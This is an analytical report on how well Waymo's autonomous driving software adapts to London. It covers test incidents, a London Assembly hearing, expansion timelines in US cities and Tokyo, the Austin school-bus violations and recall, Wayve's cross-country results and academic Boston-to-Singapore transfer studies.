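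Dead ends are not new to the system, since they are almost as common in Las Vegas as in London, but Elder Street also lacks room to turn around. The cars got out, and the reports mention no collision. However, the reports don't make clear how often the software did the reversing and how often the safety driver did, so the episode is weak evidence that the software can handle narrow streets.

It does show that adapting a system can also burden other people. The residents of Elder Street were disturbed at 4 am and, unlike Waymo's drivers and engineers, were not paid for it.

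### The takeover on the Old Kent Road

Late on 27 June a Waymo car hit a motorcyclist on the Old Kent Road in south London. The car was leaving a queue of traffic to turn right into Marcia Street, and the motorcyclist was coming the other way. People shared a passer-by's photograph online as proof that automated cars are dangerous.

Waymo told O'Malley that one of its specialists was driving manually when the car collided with a motorcyclist at low speed (O'Malley, 2026, *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into an America-style car-centric*). The motorcyclist could stand and walk afterwards and declined an ambulance. As O'Malley understands it, the software had been driving along the Old Kent Road until the car stopped in traffic, and the specialist then switched it off, pulled out and hit the motorcyclist.

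O'Malley concludes that the crash is an example of the danger of human driving, which is fair as far as the collision itself goes. But the specialist may have had a poorer view than the software gets from the roof sensors, because someone turning right in London in a left-hand-drive car sits on the side farther from oncoming traffic and can see less past the queue ahead.

The specialist's decision to take over is also evidence, but nobody has explained it publicly. It may have had nothing to do with the software's driving, for instance if the test run was over. Or the software may have hesitated to make the turn, in which case that hesitation contributed to what happened. Waymo's engineers would want to know which it was, because a right turn across oncoming traffic is one of the manoeuvres that change when driving on the left.

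US federal rules count a vehicle's self-driving software as engaged in a crash if it was running at any time in the 30 seconds before, even if a human had since taken over. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a federal report on a collision in San Francisco in June. A car pulled out in front of a Waymo vehicle, and the test driver switched to manual mode, braked and steered away, but the two still collided. The report lists the software as engaged. O'Malley doesn't say how long the specialist on the Old Kent Road had been in control. If it was less than 30 seconds, the software would also count as engaged in that collision under the US rule, although Waymo accurately said that a human was driving.

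The rule is sensible because, without it, a company could keep its software's record clean by having drivers switch the software off just before every crash. The two collisions are still different in kind, since the driver in San Francisco was trying to escape a danger and the driver in London seems to have created one.

### What the London Assembly heard

Three days before that collision, the London Assembly's Transport Committee questioned campaigners, a university researcher and three companies. The meeting was to focus on the effects on vulnerable road users, children, and older and disabled people, according to the London Assembly's *How safe are Robocabs?* (2026). Protesters in the public gallery, apparently private hire drivers worried about their jobs, interrupted the meeting several times.

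Ben Loewenstein, Waymo's head of policy for the UK and Europe, told the committee that automated vehicles would make roads safer for walking and cycling. Newham Citizen's *Taxi drivers disrupt London Assembly inquiry into autonomous vehicles* quotes him saying that the combined sensors give "a 360-degree view of the situation" and that Waymo's safety data "has been peer reviewed and independently verified". That data comes from the US, and the published accounts of the hearing include no London results from him. On another day, Nick Reed, a transport researcher who advises the government, told the committee that evidence from US cities showed that automated cars had 80% to 90% fewer crashes than human drivers, but that "London is very different to US cities".

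Tom Bogdanowicz of the London Cycling Campaign worried about cars unexpectedly driving into cycle lanes, for example to drop off passengers. Loewenstein's point about sensors only partly answers this, because a car may detect every cyclist and still stop in the wrong place. Detecting bicycles should carry over well from San Francisco, but choosing where to stop depends on London's kerbs, cycle lanes and parking rules. Detection can also fail. In February 2024, a Waymo car in San Francisco hit and injured a cyclist it had failed to detect, according to road.cc.

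The charity Cycling UK had raised similar doubts before the tests began. Densham wrote in *Driverless taxis in London must be bike safe* that "huge questions remain about their safety", especially for cyclists. Neither group opposed the technology outright. The London Cycling Campaign told road.cc that it hoped new ride-sharing services would help make London better for cycling.

Open Council Network's *Transport Committee* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the hearing, outlines the evidence from disability groups. Navi Sunnia of Transport for All and Rebecca Posner of the Research Institute for Disabled Consumers said disabled people would benefit only if companies designed the vehicles and the whole service with them in mind. They asked for automatic ramps, fixings for mobility aids and handholds. They also pointed out that a driverless car has nobody to help people get in and out, as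 a taxi driver does.

Some disabled people could gain a great deal from the service. Robin Spinks of the Royal National Institute of Blind People has welcomed Waymo's accessibility network in a statement that Waymo published. But the road tests measure how well the car drives, not whether wheelchair users can get into it.

Siddartha Khastgir, a professor at the University of Warwick, raised the possibility that automated vehicles detect children less reliably than adults, or people of some ethnicities less reliably than others. Clothing and hairstyles could also matter. If a system's training data under-represents people who are common in London, its average detection rate could be high while some Londoners face a higher risk. Waymo could check this by measuring how far away its system first detects people of each group in London, in daylight and at night.

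### The missing figures

No outside reporter appears to have published an account of riding in a Waymo in London. The independent evidence is mainly residents' complaints, photographs and videos. People are more likely to film a car breaking through police tape than one waiting properly at a zebra crossing, so this evidence is almost no use for estimating how often things go wrong.

No public report seems to describe a London crash with Waymo's software in control. Even if there were none in 380,000 autonomous miles, the true rate could be as high as one crash in about 130,000 miles (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Safety drivers will also have prevented some crashes, so the rate without them could be higher.

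The most important missing figure is the number of interventions per autonomous mile, which would be useful only with the reasons for them. Suppose safety drivers take over 100 times in 50,000 miles. Sixty of these takeovers are routine, such as at the end of a shift, and 30 are cautious ones in which the software would have handled the situation. In the other 10, a simulation of what would have happened next ends in a collision or a serious breach of the rules. The company could truthfully report 2 interventions per 1,000 miles by counting all 100 takeovers, or 0.2 by counting only the last 10.

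For years, California required companies that tested with safety drivers to report their autonomous miles and "disengagements" annually, and it published the results. A takeover counted as a disengagement if the technology failed or if safety required the driver to take over immediately. Companies had some freedom to decide which takeovers counted, so comparisons between companies were risky. The reports were better for tracking one company over time, provided its test routes and rules for drivers stayed much the same.

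California also publishes reports on individual collisions. A 2026 copy of the state DMV's form has boxes for autonomous and conventional mode. In another DMV report, Waymo described a cyclist who touched one of its stationary cars and then fell. The company was not sure the contact was a collision, but reported it anyway, partly because a news story had alleged a crash. Waymo stated that the software was engaged and a test driver was present.

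Britain does not appear to publish an equivalent series for supervised tests. The government's code of practice for trials, which is guidance rather than law, asks companies to record whether a car is in manual or automated mode. That record helps investigators after a crash but does not give the public an intervention rate. Waymo could publish its London rate voluntarily. Anyone can look up a 7 mph collision in San Francisco and see which mode the car was in, but the most detailed public account of the Old Kent Road collision appears to be O'Malley's newsletter.

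## What happened when Waymo moved to other new cities?

Waymo has opened its service in 15 US cities, so most of its earlier moves are further along than its move to London. In the US, the wait between removing the safety driver and admitting passengers has shrunk from years to months. Waymo is taking longer in Tokyo, the only city besides London where its cars drive on the left. In Austin, the service had been open for months before the school district discovered that the cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses.

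### How long each city took

| City | First testing | First rider-only driving | First public riders | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | April 2016 | November 2017 | October 2020 | 19, then 35 |
| San Francisco | 2009 | March 2022 | August 2023 | Over 12 years, then 17 months |
| Los Angeles | 2022 | Early 2023 | March 2024 | Under 15, then about 12 |
| Austin | March 2023 | March 2024 | March 2025 | 12, then 12 |
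| Atlanta | 2024 | By June 2025 | June 2025 | Under 18 in all |
| Miami | Early 2025 | November 2025 | January 2026 | About 10, then 2 |
| Dallas | 2025 | Late 2025 | February 2026 | Under 12, then 2 or 3 |
| Las Vegas, San Diego | Early 2025 | By September 2026 | September 2026 | About 19 in all |
| Denver | September 2025 | By September 2026 | September 2026 | About 12 in all |
| Tampa | After November 2025 | By September 2026 | September 2026 | Under 10 in all |
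| Tokyo | April 2025 | Not yet | Planned for 2027 | 20 so far |
| London | December 2025 | Not yet | Not yet | 12 so far |

*Public riders include people from a waiting list. Most dates are those of company announcements, and the table leaves out earlier visits to Austin and Miami.*

The second interval, from rider-only driving to public rides, has shrunk the most. Waymo ran cars without drivers for almost three years in Phoenix before it opened the service to everyone, but for only two months in Miami. The first interval should more closely reflect the work of adapting to a new city, and it has fallen less, from 19 months in Phoenix to 12 in Austin and about 10 in Miami.

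Neither interval measures technical readiness alone. Las Vegas and San Diego were first on Waymo's list of ten new cities for manual testing in 2025, according to Highways News' *Waymo driverless vehicles heading to Tokyo*. Waymo didn't announce Tampa until that November, according to The Road to Autonomy's *Waymo's Expansive Week*. All three opened in the first half of September 2026, so Tampa took about half as long as Las Vegas. When a company opens several cities at once, the interval mostly reflects when it chose to start testing in each, rather than how hard each is to drive in.

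Waymo's expansion also depends on permits, however well its cars drive. Waymo needed approval from California's utilities regulator before it could charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, and received it in August 2023. Texas required no comparable permit when Waymo opened in Austin. In New York, the state's testing permits expired on 31 March 2026, and Vital City's *Methodology* found no legal route to a commercial service there. Grayson Brulte, a policy adviser, said in Axios' *The potential roadblocks to Waymo's national rollout* (2025) that Waymo was entering places where "the policy is not ready yet". Passing a new state law can take years.

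The US rows also include only cities where Waymo has opened. Highways News reported that rides in Washington, DC, would start in 2026, but Washington was not among the 15 cities open by mid-September. Waymo may also serve only part of a city where it has opened. In Nashville, teenage riders, whom Waymo began accepting in September, can travel within an area of 50 square miles, about a tenth of the city.

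The table is therefore reasonable evidence that Waymo has become faster at opening cities, but weaker evidence that its software needs less adaptation. Waymo could show this by publishing how many local miles and software changes each city required.

### The routine for a new city

Waymo says that in every city it compares the system's driving with a proven baseline and adjusts the AI to local differences. According to Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), it then validates the changes on the road and in simulation, and releases them in regular software updates.

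As an example with invented numbers, suppose the system brakes hard 3 times per 1,000 miles in its existing cities and 5 times in a new one. Engineers sort the recordings and find that most of the extra cases happen at tram stops in the middle of the road, where passengers step down into the traffic lane. They add those recordings to the training data, simulate variants of them, and retrain the model. If the rate on the same streets falls to 3.1, the change has worked there. They then have to check that the new version doesn't brake too late for pedestrians in Phoenix.

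This comparison can reveal a local difference only if the difference affects something Waymo measures and occurs often enough to show up. Waymo doesn't define its "proven baseline" or say how close a new city has to come to it.

Waymo gives few concrete examples of local differences, and the clearest is rain. It wrote in 2023 that wet-weather testing in Miami had been "instrumental" in letting it serve riders without a driver in the rain in California and Phoenix. Those places benefited before Miami, where the service did not open until 2026. Lessons about rain are good candidates for transfer because spray affects lidar in much the same way everywhere, while lessons about how Miami drivers merge might be less useful in Phoenix.

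Before a launch, Waymo can only predict how safe the service will be. Waymo's *Safe to deploy* (2025) explains that the company sets readiness criteria in advance, then uses data from the open service to check its predictions. Waymo will therefore discover some errors in those predictions only when the cars are already carrying passengers.

### Tokyo

Tokyo is the closest comparison with London because traffic keeps left in both cities and both are crowded. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Aims to Launch in Tokyo in 2027*, also notes that Tokyo's streets are much narrower than American ones.

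Waymo announced its plans for Tokyo in December 2024 with two local partners. Nihon Kotsu, the city's largest taxi company, looks after the cars and supplies the people at the wheel, and GO runs a taxi app. According to The Robot Report, Nihon Kotsu's drivers would first drive manually to map parts of seven central wards, including Shinjuku and Shibuya, and the Waymo Driver would then adapt to left-hand traffic. The driving began in April 2025, on the schedule reported in The Robot Report's *Waymo to begin testing robotaxis on Tokyo public roads* (2025).

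By the end of March 2026 the software was driving with Nihon Kotsu crew members behind the wheel. Ichiro Kawanabe, GO's chairman, said the manual driving had covered wide main roads and narrow local streets to provide the data "necessary to adapt the Waymo Driver" to the city (Waymo, 2026). If he is right, the American system had to be adapted with local data before it could start driving in Tokyo.

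On 14 September Waymo and its partners agreed to prepare for a commercial launch. Waymo plans to start its Tokyo service with a small fleet and expand to around 100 cars, according to its *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027*. The test cars still had drivers on board, according to News On Japan's *Japan Aims to Launch First Fully Driverless Taxis in 2027*. Waymo also plans to start a driverless taxi service with Toyota in Japan in 2027, but News On Japan's *Toyota to Launch Self-Driving Taxis in 2027* reported in late October that the companies had not decided where.

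Waymo has published little about what its system learned in Tokyo. The September announcement says the cars have "learned the streets like a local", handle narrow neighbourhood roads confidently and move safely through dense crowds. It gives no intervention rate, mileage or examples of early software errors. The claims are plausible, since the partners would be unlikely to announce a launch year if the software still had trouble with basic left-hand driving, but they don't show how much local work the system needed.

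Approvals explain at least part of the wait. Waymo says the 2027 date depends on permission from national and local authorities and on validating its technology and operations. So 17 months after its cars first drove in Tokyo, Waymo had not finished that validation. In Miami, it had removed the safety drivers within a year of announcing its plans.

Waymo moved from manual to supervised driving faster in London than in Tokyo. The manual stage lasted about four months in London and may have lasted up to 11 in Tokyo. This would make sense if lessons about driving on the left carried over from Tokyo. But Waymo also had newer software by then, and it may have started the manual stage in London with a tighter timetable.

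Success in Tokyo would not show that Waymo can handle some of London's problems. Japan generally requires car owners to have a parking space off the street, so its narrow roads seldom have the long rows of parked cars that force London drivers to take turns. A car could learn in Tokyo to pass oncoming vehicles with centimetres to spare and still be poor at judging which driver will pull in on a London street. Tokyo also has very few roundabouts.

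### School buses in Austin

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign on an arm that swings out from the side. In Texas, drivers must stop for a stopped bus with its lights flashing and its arm out, and wait until it moves again, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. On an undivided road, traffic in both directions must stop, because children may cross in front of the bus.

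On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. It stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, opened an investigation in October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA noted that Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week and judged that similar incidents had likely happened before.

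The news from Atlanta prompted Austin's school district to check footage from its own bus cameras. Its drivers had not reported any problem with Waymo, the district's assistant police chief said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, a letter dated 20 November 2025, Austin ISD's lawyers told Waymo that its cars had illegally passed school buses 19 times since the school year began in August, an average of 1.5 times a week. Five of those violations came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place. In one of the five, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the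 afternoon until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

Waymo refused to suspend the service. It said it had identified a software fault that could make a car slow or stop for a bus and then drive on, and had updated the software on 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. On 10 December Waymo filed a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles. A recall for a fault like this is a software update that the company registers with the regulator and that cars can receive without going to a garage.

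The violations continued, and the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The five violations added in eight weeks don't show that the update had helped, because schools were closed for about three of those weeks. At the old rate, the district would have expected seven or eight violations in the other five weeks, and chance alone would produce five or fewer about one time in four. Waymo nevertheless spoke of "material improvement" in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

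The violation on 12 January had a different, or at least an additional, cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, described it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on the other side of a road with four through lanes. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers passed the same bus. Nobody was hurt, and the report does not give a probable cause.

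In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, to assess whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported the agency's finding that most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The total number of incidents is not public, but at least 14 of Austin's violations happened before 5 November 2025. If NHTSA's total includes those, it must also include at least 15 from after the fix. Austin's own count to mid-January includes at most 10 from after the fix, so at least five would have happened later or elsewhere.

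Waymo says it has had no citations for passing school buses since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). About 20 school weeks passed between then and the new inquiry, and Austin's original rate would have produced 30 violations in that time. If the cameras and the police caught every violation, the fault is now much rarer. The inquiry is still open, and Waymo had to work on the software for at least four more months after first calling it fixed.

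Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally, an estimated 42 million times a year across the US, according to Education Week (2026). NewsNation reported that Austin's school district had mailed more than 6,700 citations since August. The district's count for Waymo at the time of that report was 19, or about one in 350. Waymo's cars were doing better than human drivers only if they made up more than one in 350 of the vehicles that came upon a stopped bus. Nobody has published that share, so Waymo's comparison with human drivers can't be checked.

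### Was it a failure of transfer?

Most of the evidence suggests that the fault was not specific to Austin. Cars in Atlanta had the same problem. The recall covered software from the 20 August 2025 release up to the 5 November release, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. If the August release introduced the fault, cars in every city would have received it, including those in Phoenix, where Waymo had served the public since 2020. School buses look much alike across the US, and Waymo's description of the fault suggests that the cars often noticed the bus but failed to keep waiting. On this view, the new software made the driving worse everywhere, and Austin happened to have cameras that recorded it.

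Some evidence points the other way. Education Week notes that state laws differ on whether drivers must stop on four-lane roads or roads with a median. A model that had learned mainly from places with looser rules could proceed when Texas law required it to wait. Waymo also worked with the Austin district to record different patterns of bus lights, which suggests that its existing data may not have been varied enough. Education Week also reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations "since May 2025". If the first was in May, the problem is older than the August release.

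Waymo could settle whether its software transferred poorly to Austin by comparing the share of stopped school buses that the same version illegally passed in Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. A much higher rate in Austin would point to poor transfer, while similar rates would point to a general fault. Footage from Austin's school buses in spring 2025, if the district still has it, would also show whether the older software illegally passed buses less often there.

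The Austin case shows that a company can think a move has gone well when it has not. Waymo's service there had been open for about five months when the school year began, and the school bus violations went unreported until the school district reviewed its videos. The safety researcher Philip Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the known cases are probably the "tip of an iceberg", because many places have no cameras on their buses.

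Britain has no equivalent law about passing school buses, so this exact failure can't recur in London. The closest counterpart is the school crossing patrol, a person who steps into the road with a sign on a pole. Drivers must stop and wait until the patrol lets them go. As with a school bus, a Waymo car would have to recognise an occasional signal near children and stay stopped until it ended. If the car asked a remote assistant for help, that person would need to know what the sign means in Britain.

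### Closed ramps and roadworks

Temporary changes to the road caused another recall in June 2026. It covered nearly 4,000 Waymo cars and followed several incidents in which cars drove past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

When a ramp is closed, the map still shows a normal way onto or off a road, while cones or a barrier show that it is shut. The planned route still uses the ramp, and widely spaced cones may leave a gap big enough for a car. A human driver understands that the cones mark a closed line, even across the gaps.

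If Waymo's cars drive through 1,000 altered construction zones a day, which fits Dolgov's remark from 2024, that is 365,000 a year. Ten failures would be only one in 36,500, but would still put workers in danger ten times. If closed ramps make up a small share of these zones, the success rate in ordinary roadworks is also weak evidence of how well the cars handle them.

This gap, too, has more to do with a type of road situation than with a particular city. Ramps are found mainly on the fast roads where Waymo had only recently begun carrying passengers, and where it paused driverless operation in November. But such a weakness can matter more in some cities than in others. If London has far more roadworks than San Francisco, as Wayve's chief executive says, a failure rate that is tolerable in California could lead to many more incidents in London.

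### What testing found and what it missed

Before its launches, Waymo seems to have handled permanent, common differences between cities well. It now carries passengers in cities as different as Miami, which has a strict grid, and Atlanta, where fewer than one junction in six is a four-way crossing. It learned to drive in heavy rain during tests. In Tokyo, its software drives on the left under supervision, though nobody outside the company knows how well. Test cars encounter these conditions every day, or every wet day in the case of rain, so engineers soon have thousands of examples.

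The school buses and the closed ramps both involve a temporary signal that overrides the normal rules of the road. Such situations are uncommon and have little to do with a city's overall character. If Austin accounted for a tenth of Waymo's two million weekly miles in autumn 2025, then 1.5 school bus violations a week works out to one every 133,000 miles. A supervised test of 50,000 miles would have had a 69% chance of including none, even with the fault in the software. The chance would have been higher if Waymo had tested mostly in summer or outside school hours. A safety driver who braked in time might also have recorded the event as a routine intervention.

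Waymo could look for such cases instead of waiting to meet them. In Austin, it could have asked the school district for a parked bus with its lights on and driven past it a hundred times in different traffic. It did collect data with the district, but only after the violations became known. For London, engineers could list the temporary signals that British drivers must obey, such as a school crossing patrol or a worker turning a stop-and-go board, and stage each of them on a closed course. The list would still omit any situation nobody had thought of, and a new version of the software could fail a test that an earlier version had passed.

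## What do other companies and published experiments show about moving between cities?

Wayve, Waymo's British rival, developed its software in London and then took it to the US. It has published rough figures for how much better its system drove after training on local data, but Waymo has not published any for London. Academic researchers have run similar tests with smaller systems, training a driving model in one city and testing it in another.

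### How Wayve's system learns

Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, committed to end-to-end learning in 2017, when most developers relied on hand-written rules, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*. In Wayve's version, one neural network learns to turn raw sensor data into driving. It learns to handle roundabouts from many recordings of people driving around them, rather than from a written rule. Training adjusts the network until it drives in a similar way.

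Wayve's system does not use high-definition maps, so it has to find the lanes and work out who has priority from its sensor readings. Wayve relies on varied data instead. Its *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) lists data from the company's own fleets in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo, and recordings from carmakers and other companies' fleets.

### From Britain to the US, Germany and Japan

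Wayve started testing in the US in late 2024, first with a system that had not been trained on driving on the right. It then added American data in stages. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports the American and German results below, and EVMagz reports the Japanese one.

| Move | Side of the road | Local data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain to the US | Left to right | 100 hours | 5 times better than on arrival |
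| Britain to the US | Left to right | 500 hours in total | 40 times better than on arrival |
| Britain and the US to Germany | Right, as in the US | None | 3 times better than on arrival in the US |
| Earlier markets to Japan | Left, as in Britain | 1% of the data, after a month | 2 times better than before |

*The fortyfold figure could also be read as an improvement on the result after 100 hours.*

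These figures come from Wayve, and people sat in the cars ready to take over. EV Magazine says the system matched its British performance after the 500 hours, which Wayve collected over eight weeks. Wayve's press release, reprinted in Automotive World's *Wayve demonstrates generalizable AI driving in the US*, more cautiously describes the system as "approaching" that level.

If the system ended up about level with its British performance, it must have driven roughly 40 times worse than that when it first arrived in the US. That gap is larger than in the invented example at the start, where the system needed help 20 times as often in the new city. By the same reasoning, the system was still about 13 times worse than its British level when it first drove in Germany. Wayve could truthfully say its system adapts quickly, but the same figures suggest it drove badly in a new country before it had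 local data.

Neither account of the American results defines "better". It may refer to the distance between interventions or to a score that combines several things. UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025) calls the measure for Japan an internal metric. The ratio also doesn't show how well the system drove. A system that improved fortyfold could have gone from one intervention every half mile to one every 20 miles, and still be far from ready to drive without a human, or from one every 250 miles to one every 10,000, and be much closer.

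How well a system already drives also affects how much local data it needs. At 12.5 mph, the average speed in Waymo's scaling study, 500 hours of driving is about 6,300 miles. Over that distance, a system that needs help every 20 miles would have more than 300 problems for engineers to correct, while one that needs help every 10,000 miles would probably have one or none. So Wayve's 500 hours may be enough to learn American driving to the standard of a supervised car, but it is a poor estimate of what Waymo needs in London. Waymo had driven tens of thousands of manual miles there by April, which would be around 4,000 hours if the total was 50,000 miles at the same speed.

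The direction of the move also matters. A British system moving to the US has to learn four-way stops, merging from short slip roads and turning right on red. Wayve tested these skills separately and found that pass rates rose as it increased the American data from 10 hours to 500. If the system doesn't learn to turn on red, it waits for green and holds up the driver behind. A US system moving to London has to unlearn turning on red, and it drives through a red light if it fails to.

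Wayve presents the German result as evidence that training in more countries makes it easier to adapt to the next one. That is plausible, and EV Magazine reports that models trained on both British and American data made smaller errors in every region, including Germany. But Germans drive on the right, so the system's US training had already covered the most obvious change from British roads. A fairer test would compare two systems in Germany, one trained on British and American driving and the other on the same amount of driving from Britain and another country that drives on the right. If they did equally well, the side of the road could explain much of the threefold difference.

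Wayve's results in Japan are harder to interpret because the company gave the amount of local data as a percentage of the total, not in hours. After three months, Wayve had a single model for all its markets, with Japanese recordings making up 2% of the data. According to EVMagz, performance improved by up to 275% in Japan, 210% in the US, 190% in Germany and 150% in Britain.

The 275% gain in Japan means the system drove 3.75 times as well, and the 150% gain in Britain means it drove 2.5 times as well. If both gains are measured from the same date, the factor for Japan is only 1.5 times the factor for Britain, where the system had nothing new to adapt to. Much of Japan's gain could therefore have come from a better model rather than from Japanese data. The same problem would affect any comparison of Waymo's driving in London in April and in December, since Waymo also updates its software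 for every city. Measuring the effect of London data would require comparing two versions that differ only in whether they trained on it.

Moving a driving system to a new type of vehicle can require about as much adaptation as moving it to a new country. Wayve reported an eightfold improvement after 100 hours of data from a new type of vehicle, compared with a fivefold improvement after 100 hours of US data. Waymo may face a similar problem if it replaces its London Jaguars.

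### What "zero-shot" means in 500 cities

In 2025 Wayve began using one model to drive cars around the world, to show that it could work without retraining. The first stage covered 90 cities in 90 days, across Europe, North America and Asia. The cars drove for over 10,000 hours under supervision, half of them in dense urban areas, and Wayve says they used no high-definition maps or region-specific programming. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor in Wayve, now puts the total at more than 500 cities.

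The pension plan describes this driving as "zero-shot", meaning that Wayve did not fine-tune the model for a city before driving there. A city can therefore count as zero-shot even if Wayve already had data from it. Of the first 90 cities, 62% were new to Wayve's test fleet, but 47% had at least some data from carmakers or other companies. Only 14%, or about 13 cities, had none. Wayve could have measured an initial gap, as this account defines it, only in those 13 cities.

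The tour is decent evidence that the system can handle unfamiliar roads. Wayve's examples include hairpin bends in the Swiss Alps and backstreets in Yokohama, which a system relying on memorised routes could not have driven. However, Wayve published no takeover rates with its account of the 90 cities. The average city got about 110 hours of driving, or 1,400 miles at 12.5 mph. The safety driver could have taken over every 10 miles, or about 140 times per city, without contradicting Wayve's description.

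Wayve could fairly easily make the tour much more informative by reporting interventions per 1,000 miles separately for cities where it has plenty of data, a little data and no data, on similar types of road. A small difference between the groups would support its claim that the model has learned general driving skills. Waymo could make the same comparison across its US cities by testing its system in each new city before training it on any recordings from there.

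### A locally trained system in London

On 3 September 2026 Wayve and Uber began carrying passengers in London in electric Ford Mustangs. CBS News reported 15 cars, while Kersley counted 12. Transport for London, the city's transport authority, had approved up to 15 for a one-year trial, according to the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026).

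Every car has a human driver on board. The cars are licensed as ordinary private hire vehicles, not as automated vehicles (newmobility.news, *London clears Wayve and Uber for supervised robotaxi rides*, 2026). When passengers request a normal Uber, the app may offer them a Wayve car, which they can decline. Rides can go anywhere in London except to and from airports, according to Wayve (2026). The service covers about six times the area in which Waymo planned to test, although Waymo has far more cars.

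We would expect a system that needs no detailed maps to cover the larger area. The area is weaker evidence of how well the system drives, because the human can take over on any street it handles badly. A New York Times reporter rode past Westminster Abbey and Big Ben with Kendall. According to the reporter's account, republished in The Irish Times, the driver kept his hands in his lap through pedestrian crossings and construction zones. That is a good sign, but it was a single trip on which the company was showing its car to a journalist.

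Wayve has driven autonomously in London since 2020, and its cars there still carry safety drivers. This is partly for legal reasons, since Wayve and Uber still need approval to operate without one, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026). The human in a Waymo car in London is therefore not a sign that American software has transferred badly, because cars using a system developed in London carry one too.

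Comparing Waymo's cars with Wayve's could help show whether any trouble Waymo has in London arises because the streets are hard for every automated car or because its system was trained elsewhere. Suppose Wayve's system needs help twice as often on streets with parked cars on both sides as on wide roads. If the same is true of Waymo's system, the parked cars are probably hard for any system to deal with. If Waymo's system needs help six times as often on those streets as on wide roads, inexperience with London is the more likely cause. The comparison would be imperfect because the two companies use different sensors and give their safety drivers different instructions.

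Neither company appears to have published the figures for such a comparison. Single incidents are also hard to interpret when the company is unknown. The cab driver's story about two autonomous cars stuck face to face near Tower Bridge is one example, because the article doesn't identify the cars as Wayve's or Waymo's.

Siddartha Khastgir, the Warwick professor who gave evidence to the London Assembly in June, thinks the main immediate value of Wayve's service is the safety evidence it can produce. In the University of Warwick's *Professor Siddartha Khastgir, Head of Safe Autonomy at WMG, comments*, he repeated his view that technology tested elsewhere "cannot simply be assumed to be ready for London". Fifteen cars each driving 100 miles a day would have covered about 140,000 miles between the launch and early December. If someone outside the company sees the data, that is enough to learn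 a good deal about ordinary encounters with cyclists and pedestrians.

### Models that learned in Boston and drove in Singapore

Academic experiments are much smaller, but the researchers define their measures and publish how well a system performs in a new city before they adapt it. Many of these experiments use Boston and Singapore, because two large public datasets, nuScenes and nuPlan, contain driving from both. Traffic keeps right in Boston and left in Singapore, so moving a system between them tests one of the changes Waymo faced in London.

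*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes an experiment with SparseDrive, a research model that plans a path from camera images. The researchers trained it only on Boston data from nuScenes and tested it in three districts of Singapore. They measured the average distance between the model's planned path and the human driver's, and how often the planned path would have led to a collision.

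| Test area | Path error | Path error after adaptation | Collision rate | Collision rate after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | – | 0.01% | – |
| Holland Village, Singapore | 1.32 m | 1.25 m | 0.51% | 0.47% |
| One-North, Singapore | 1.06 m | 0.90 m | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Queenstown, Singapore | 1.08 m | 0.98 m | 0.10% | 0.06% |

The path error roughly doubled in Singapore, and the collision rate rose by a factor of between 10 and 51, so a modest average loss of accuracy can accompany a much larger increase in serious mistakes. The model did much worse in Holland Village than in Queenstown. Traffic keeps left in both, so the difference must come from something else, such as the districts' layout or how busy the recorded streets were. A single figure for Singapore would have hidden this difference, and a single figure for London could hide one between Hackney and Ealing.

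The experiment used test-time adaptation, in which the model adjusts itself to new scenes as it processes them, without human-labelled local data. In One-North, the path error fell by 0.16 metres, which is 36% of the 0.45-metre gap between One-North and Boston. In Holland Village, adaptation closed only 10% of the gap. For collisions, it closed 8% to 46%. Most of the gap remained, which suggests that a car can't get used to a new city just by driving around in it without further training.

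*RoCA* (2025) describes another experiment that moved SparseDrive from Boston to Singapore. The model's path error in Singapore was 0.544 metres and its collision rate was 0.114%. The RoCA method lowered the error by about a tenth, to 0.492 metres, and the collision rate by about a sixth, to 0.096%. The starting error was only about half of what the other experiment found in any of the three districts, probably because the researchers trained or scored the model differently. No single number describes how hard it is to move from Boston to Singapore, because the result depends heavily on the set-up.

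### How much of the failure comes from the move?

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues raised a simple model's success rate in Singapore from 42% to around 90% by having it practise on the local map. For comparison, they trained a similar model on Singapore recordings, using the same number of scenarios as for the Boston model. It succeeded in only 55% of trips.

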